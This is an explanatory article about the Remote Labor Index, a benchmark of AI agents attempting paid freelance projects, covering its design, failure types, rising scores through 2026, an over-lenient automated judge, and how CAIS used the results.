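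The agents ran in different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and working environment. Manus and ChatGPT agent used their developers' own scaffolds. Sonnet 4.5 used one from Scale AI that let it operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, with extra instructions to take and check screenshots of its work. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used OpenHands, a command-line scaffold, with added tools for generating images, speech and video. The researchers tested GPT-5 in both the desktop and command-line scaffolds and reported the better result, which was four successful projects with the command line, compared with two with the desktop.

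The agents could not ask questions. They could spend up to $30 on each project but spent an average of $2.34, and every one stopped before reaching the limit. The desktop agent had a default time limit of one hour, for projects that took the median professional 11.5 hours. In 2026, CAIS allowed agents up to 24 hours and at least $50 per project, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The launch scores reflect cheap and often short attempts, and the agents might have done better with more time and more encouragement to revise their work.

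At $2.34 each, attempts at all 240 projects would cost about $560, which is less than the $1,720 Manus earned. But someone would also have had to find the six good deliverables among the 240, which would take one person more than 45 hours at the evaluators' pace, so a client who gave everything to an agent might not have made money. Autoflation leaves out the cost of this checking and of the failed attempts.

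### What went wrong and what worked

The researchers sorted the problems described in about 400 evaluations into four groups. Some deliverables had more than one kind of problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
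| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes between 3D views |

Scale AI describes a jewelry project in which the agent was supposed to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. The agent ignored the picture of the ring and generated two new ones, which looked amateurish and didn't match each other.

Other failures were harder to spot. The Washington Post shows a floor plan by the best AI system that looks plausible on its own but gets the client's sketch completely wrong. In another project, agents made interactive dashboards of happiness around the world that seemed adequate at first but had missing countries, overlapping text and legends in the wrong colors. An agent made a playable web game but ignored the client's request for a brewing theme. A person had made the game for $1,485, and Sonnet 4.5 could produce its version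 for less than $30.

The successes were mostly in audio and images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and combined voice-overs with intro and outro music. Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements from a client's recipe pictures. Agents also did well at writing reports, collecting data from the web and writing code for interactive charts.

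Scale AI concluded that agents are good at creating things from scratch from a simple prompt, and bad at complex editing or following a precise brief with many steps. The ring and the earbuds fit this description, but separating a voice from its accompaniment does not, because it is editing. The six agents had at most 25 successful projects among them, which is too few to establish much of a pattern. A simpler explanation for some of the audio successes is that the job was short and well defined, and software for it already existed.

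### The link to the AGI Score

The research team, which included Hendrycks, traced many of the failures to weaknesses in the abilities that "A Definition of AGI" measures. Agents often couldn't check their own work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means viewing the work from several angles or trying it out. They did better on projects that mostly involved processing text or generating images. This is consistent with GPT-5's cognitive profile, which is much stronger in reading and writing than in vision.

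Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post that the agents' failures had two main causes. Agents have poor visual understanding, such as trouble working out how an object would look after a rotation, and they lack the long-term memory needed to learn from mistakes and feedback. Poor visual understanding explains the bad 3D models and floor plans well. The lack of memory explains these results less convincingly, because the agents got no client feedback during a project and the desktop agent normally had only an hour. Memory would matter much more in the long-term jobs that the RLI leaves out.

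Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the newspaper another explanation, that agents often don't use the tools a professional would. A designer makes a 3D model in visual software, while an agent usually tries to make it by writing code, because its developers trained it mainly on text and programming. GPT-5's better score with the command line is consistent with this, although the difference was only two projects. Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, told Tech Brew that agents had trouble with complicated tools, ambiguous instructions and long tasks.

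If tools are the main problem, better scaffolds and practice with professional software should raise the automation rate quickly, even if the models' underlying abilities stay the same. If the main problem is that models can't see what is wrong with a drawing, better drawing software will help much less. The launch experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't vary the tools and the models' visual abilities separately.

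## How the Remote Labor Index was received and how scores rose in 2026

Much of the first coverage took the 2.5% as reassurance. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* advised readers to bring up the result the next time someone claimed that AI would replace all remote workers within five years. The launch results can't support that rebuttal, because they showed only how agents performed in late 2025. A five-year forecast also needs a rate of improvement, and there was almost no data on that yet. The article did mention that newer models were getting higher Elo scores and that the gap between agents and people was closing. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the paper behind the benchmark, had claimed only that agents were performing "near the floor."

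### Why GDPval gave a different picture

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a result much more favorable to AI. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations created the tasks in its benchmark, GDPval, from their own work. Other professionals compare an AI's output with a person's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model OpenAI tested at launch, matched or beat the person on 47.6% of the tasks. A figure close to 50% looks like human parity, because two equally good people who never tied would each win half the time.

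Both results can be true because the benchmarks contain different work. GDPval tasks took people about seven hours on average, compared with 28.9 for RLI projects, and GDPval's instructions specified the output closely. Many GDPval tasks called for a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which an AI system can produce mainly by writing text and code. Many RLI projects require a video or a 3D model, and the benchmark excludes content writing. An AI system that can draft a good legal memo but can't make a 3D model of an earbud would do well on GDPval and badly on the RLI.

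In 2026, estimates of how much work AI can do still depended heavily on who chose the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but about 21% on the RLI. Professional work without pictures can be hard for AI too. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored just 12% on its benchmark, which includes chip design, quantitative trading and materials science.

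### Weaknesses in the design

The RLI drew far less debate than the AGI Score. Its main weaknesses follow from its published design, and no prominent critic seems to have pressed most of them.

One published objection came from United Nations University, which pointed out that the team had left out customer service and project management. It considered these even harder to automate and concluded that the 2.5% was "for the easy stuff." This is half right, because the team also left out writing, which made the index harder. Such choices matter a lot when scores are near zero. If the index had also included 24 writing projects and Manus had passed half of them, its automation rate would have been 18 out of 264, or 6.8%. If the best agent of November 2026, which scored 41.3%, had passed all 24, its rate would have been 46.6%. The rise between the two would then be about sevenfold instead of more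 than sixteenfold, but it would hardly change in percentage points. Percentage points are therefore a safer way to describe progress on the RLI than multiples.

The mix of projects is a related problem. Of the seven kinds of work the Center for AI Safety lists as examples, five are 3D design, architecture, graphic design, video and audio, and most office workers do none of these. If models' vision improves, the automation rate could rise quickly even if their accounting barely changes. Kan and colleagues would go further and not try to cover the economy evenly. They think AI's first trillion dollars of revenue will come from a few sectors where it pays off best, so a benchmark of the best models should concentrate on those.

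A bigger gap is that evaluators never compared a second freelancer's work with the first's, so the human pass rate is unknown. It is probably well below 100%. Because a tie counts as a pass, a second freelancer exactly as good as the first should pass at least half the time. But the team selected the projects partly for their quality, so an ordinary freelancer might pass less often than that. A score of 41.3% could therefore be far from an ordinary freelancer's or quite close to it. Paying people to redo 50 of the projects for this comparison would cost about $32,000 at the average price.

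The automation rate also ignores partial help. If a designer uses an agent's rough draft to finish an 11.5-hour project in half the time, she saves nearly six hours, but the agent still fails the project. Exposure scores, an older way of estimating AI's effect on jobs, have the opposite bias. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely cited set, from 2023, which counts a task as exposed if a language model can at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. On that measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. This is compatible with an automation rate of 2.5%, because saving someone time is much easier than replacing the whole job.

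AI that helps with only part of a project already appears to be changing freelance work in ways a pass-or-fail test can't detect. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

The freelancers' self-reported prices and hours are a smaller worry because the automation rate uses neither. They do affect dollars earned, autoflation and any attempt to relate success to project length.

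### From 4% to 41%

Scores rose slowly at first. Manus 1.6 Max reached 2.9%, then Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 4.17% in the company's Claude Cowork scaffold. Newer models didn't always do well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed three projects, only one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had at launch.

In July 2026 CAIS published results for three more models, all of which beat the previous record. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best by a wide margin. The first reports, including one by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Import AI 464*, 2026), put its score at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), says the missing 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. If Fable 5 had failed all of them, it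 would have scored 14.6%. CAIS has since changed the score to 15.8%, which matches 38 successes in 240, the total Fable 5 would have if it had passed three of the missing projects.

These are the main results from the launch to November 2026.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
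| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% | About 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% | About 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Among the July deliverables, Fable 5's version of the ring project from the launch was much better than any earlier AI's, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. The animations in an advertisement for a tree-care company had become smoother and followed the voice-over better. CAIS judged that a client would still have rejected Fable 5's versions of all three projects.

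Anthropic, which made the winning model, reported the November figures itself in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Scale AI runs the index's human evaluations and accepts requests from developers, so humans probably judged the November results. How directly those scores compare with July's depends on who judged them and how much each agent could spend. Fable 5.2 also cost less per token than its predecessor, so the same budget would have bought more work.

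*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. This is consistent with Fable 5.2 still failing most RLI projects.

### Better models or better conditions

Agents had much more to work with in July 2026 than at launch.

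| Condition | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time | One hour by default for the desktop agent | Up to 24 hours |
| Tools | Command line or desktop, depending on the agent | Both together, with over 30 professional applications |
| Checking | The agent checks its own work | A separate critic agent reviews it |

The higher spending cap probably did little by itself, since the agents tested at launch had used, on average, less than a tenth of their cap. They stopped because they judged the work finished. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added a critic, a second agent that opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The first agent keeps revising until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. CAIS says this improves the results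 and lets agents turn a larger budget into better work, but it doesn't say how large the improvement is.

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the clearest evidence for better models. Both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold with the same software and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20. Two equally good agents would differ that much only about 1% of the time. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its tokens cost more, and CAIS had set both caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. The model therefore probably explains most of the gap. The five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

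The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is much harder to interpret. The score doubled, but the model, the scaffold and the working conditions all changed. CAIS published no score for an older model under the July conditions, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Rerunning Opus 4.6 with a $50 cap would show how much of the rise came from the setup. It would cost at most $12,000 in computing and take about 137 hours of evaluators' time at the launch pace.

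The new conditions are arguably fairer, since a real client probably wouldn't stop an agent after an hour. They also make the economics less one-sided than at launch. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on all 240 projects, the bill would be $36,000. If the successful projects made up 15.8% of the total value, hiring people to do them would have cost about $22,800. Actual spending was presumably lower, but a client who couldn't tell in advance which projects would succeed might still have lost money. At 41.3%, the successful work would be worth about $59,500, and the client would come out ahead, not counting the cost of having someone check it.

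### An automated judge that passed too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an automated judge built from a leading AI model. The judge opens an agent's work and a professional's work in real applications, then decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The team adjusted one threshold until the judge passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%, and then tested it on two models whose work it had not evaluated before.

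| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 15. It was better at ranking models, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the human ones (1 would mean an identical order). CAIS therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, although CAIS names only six models in the exercise, and the judge's scores showed almost none of the gap that people found between the two new ones.

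According to CAIS, this is because judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. A grader can detect the fake bathroom picture only by opening the 3D file and checking the geometry, and agents are still poor at using that kind of software. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, where its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

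The critic agent may have added to the inflation. The critic, itself an AI, had already sent back whatever looked wrong to it before the judge saw the July work. The remaining flaws would tend to be ones that an AI misses, and a threshold set on earlier agents' cruder failures wouldn't allow for them. If so, some of the inflation came from the new setup and would have appeared even with older models.

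Between July and November, the score for Anthropic's Opus line rose from 8.3% to about 21%, and the score for its Fable line rose from 15.8% to 41.3%. Both scores grew to roughly two and a half times their July values, and the automated judge inflated scores by a similar factor. It therefore matters who judged the November runs, because a score from an automated judge would need to be lowered substantially. The similarity isn't evidence that Anthropic used such a judge, and several months of better models could easily produce the same rise.

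### Why longer projects weren't harder

Researchers often summarize an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The evaluation group METR developed the method mainly on software tasks. It fits a curve such as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

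The Center for AI Safety found that on the RLI, the success rates of the models it examined were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. The formula then gives absurd answers. For an agent that passes one in 12 projects of the median length, 11.5 hours, a nearly flat curve with *β* at 0.1 would give a time horizon of less than two millionths of a second.

CAIS attributes this to the variety of the work. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional but beyond an agent, while an agent may need only minutes for coding or digital art that would take a person hours. Longer projects could still be harder within each field, with the mix of fields hiding the pattern. Opus 4.8 had only 20 successes, too few to check this, since five groups by length would have about four each. Errors in the freelancers' reported hours would also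 flatten the curve, although they would have to be large to hide a steep fall across projects that took up to 450 hours.

Task length makes little difference to scores within the RLI, so the higher scores on GDPval probably have more to do with the kind of work involved than with the shorter length of the tasks.

### How researchers and CAIS have used the index

Lund and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere's research lab, present the RLI as a remedy for outdated exposure scores. Researchers and policy analysts still rely on the 2023 scores, for which people and a language model judged task descriptions. The RLI measures what agents can actually deliver, and its creators can update it as models improve. It has not replaced studies that compare exposure with employment, because an automation rate alone doesn't measure whether anyone has lost work.

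Because scores on the index change quickly, descriptions of them can go out of date. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page in its collection of benchmarks, takes its results from the public leaderboards but still describes the scores as in the low single digits.

CAIS has used the index in its own campaigning. In July 2026 its public engagement team launched a dashboard that uses job cuts attributed to AI and the average salaries of the affected workers to estimate lost wages per person in each US state. The announcement, *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), cites the RLI's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% and a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first half of the year.

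The two figures are less closely related than the announcement suggests. The best published RLI score was no higher than 4.17% while companies were making those cuts, so agents that could complete whole freelance projects are unlikely to explain most of the cuts. Employers may have been using AI to help the remaining staff do more or to replace kinds of work that the RLI leaves out, or they may have been acting on what they expected AI to do later. Some may have cited AI because it was a convenient reason to give.

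CAIS acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work. The last omission can be large. For example, a software engineer who loses a $90,000 job and finds another at the same salary four months later has lost $30,000 in wages.
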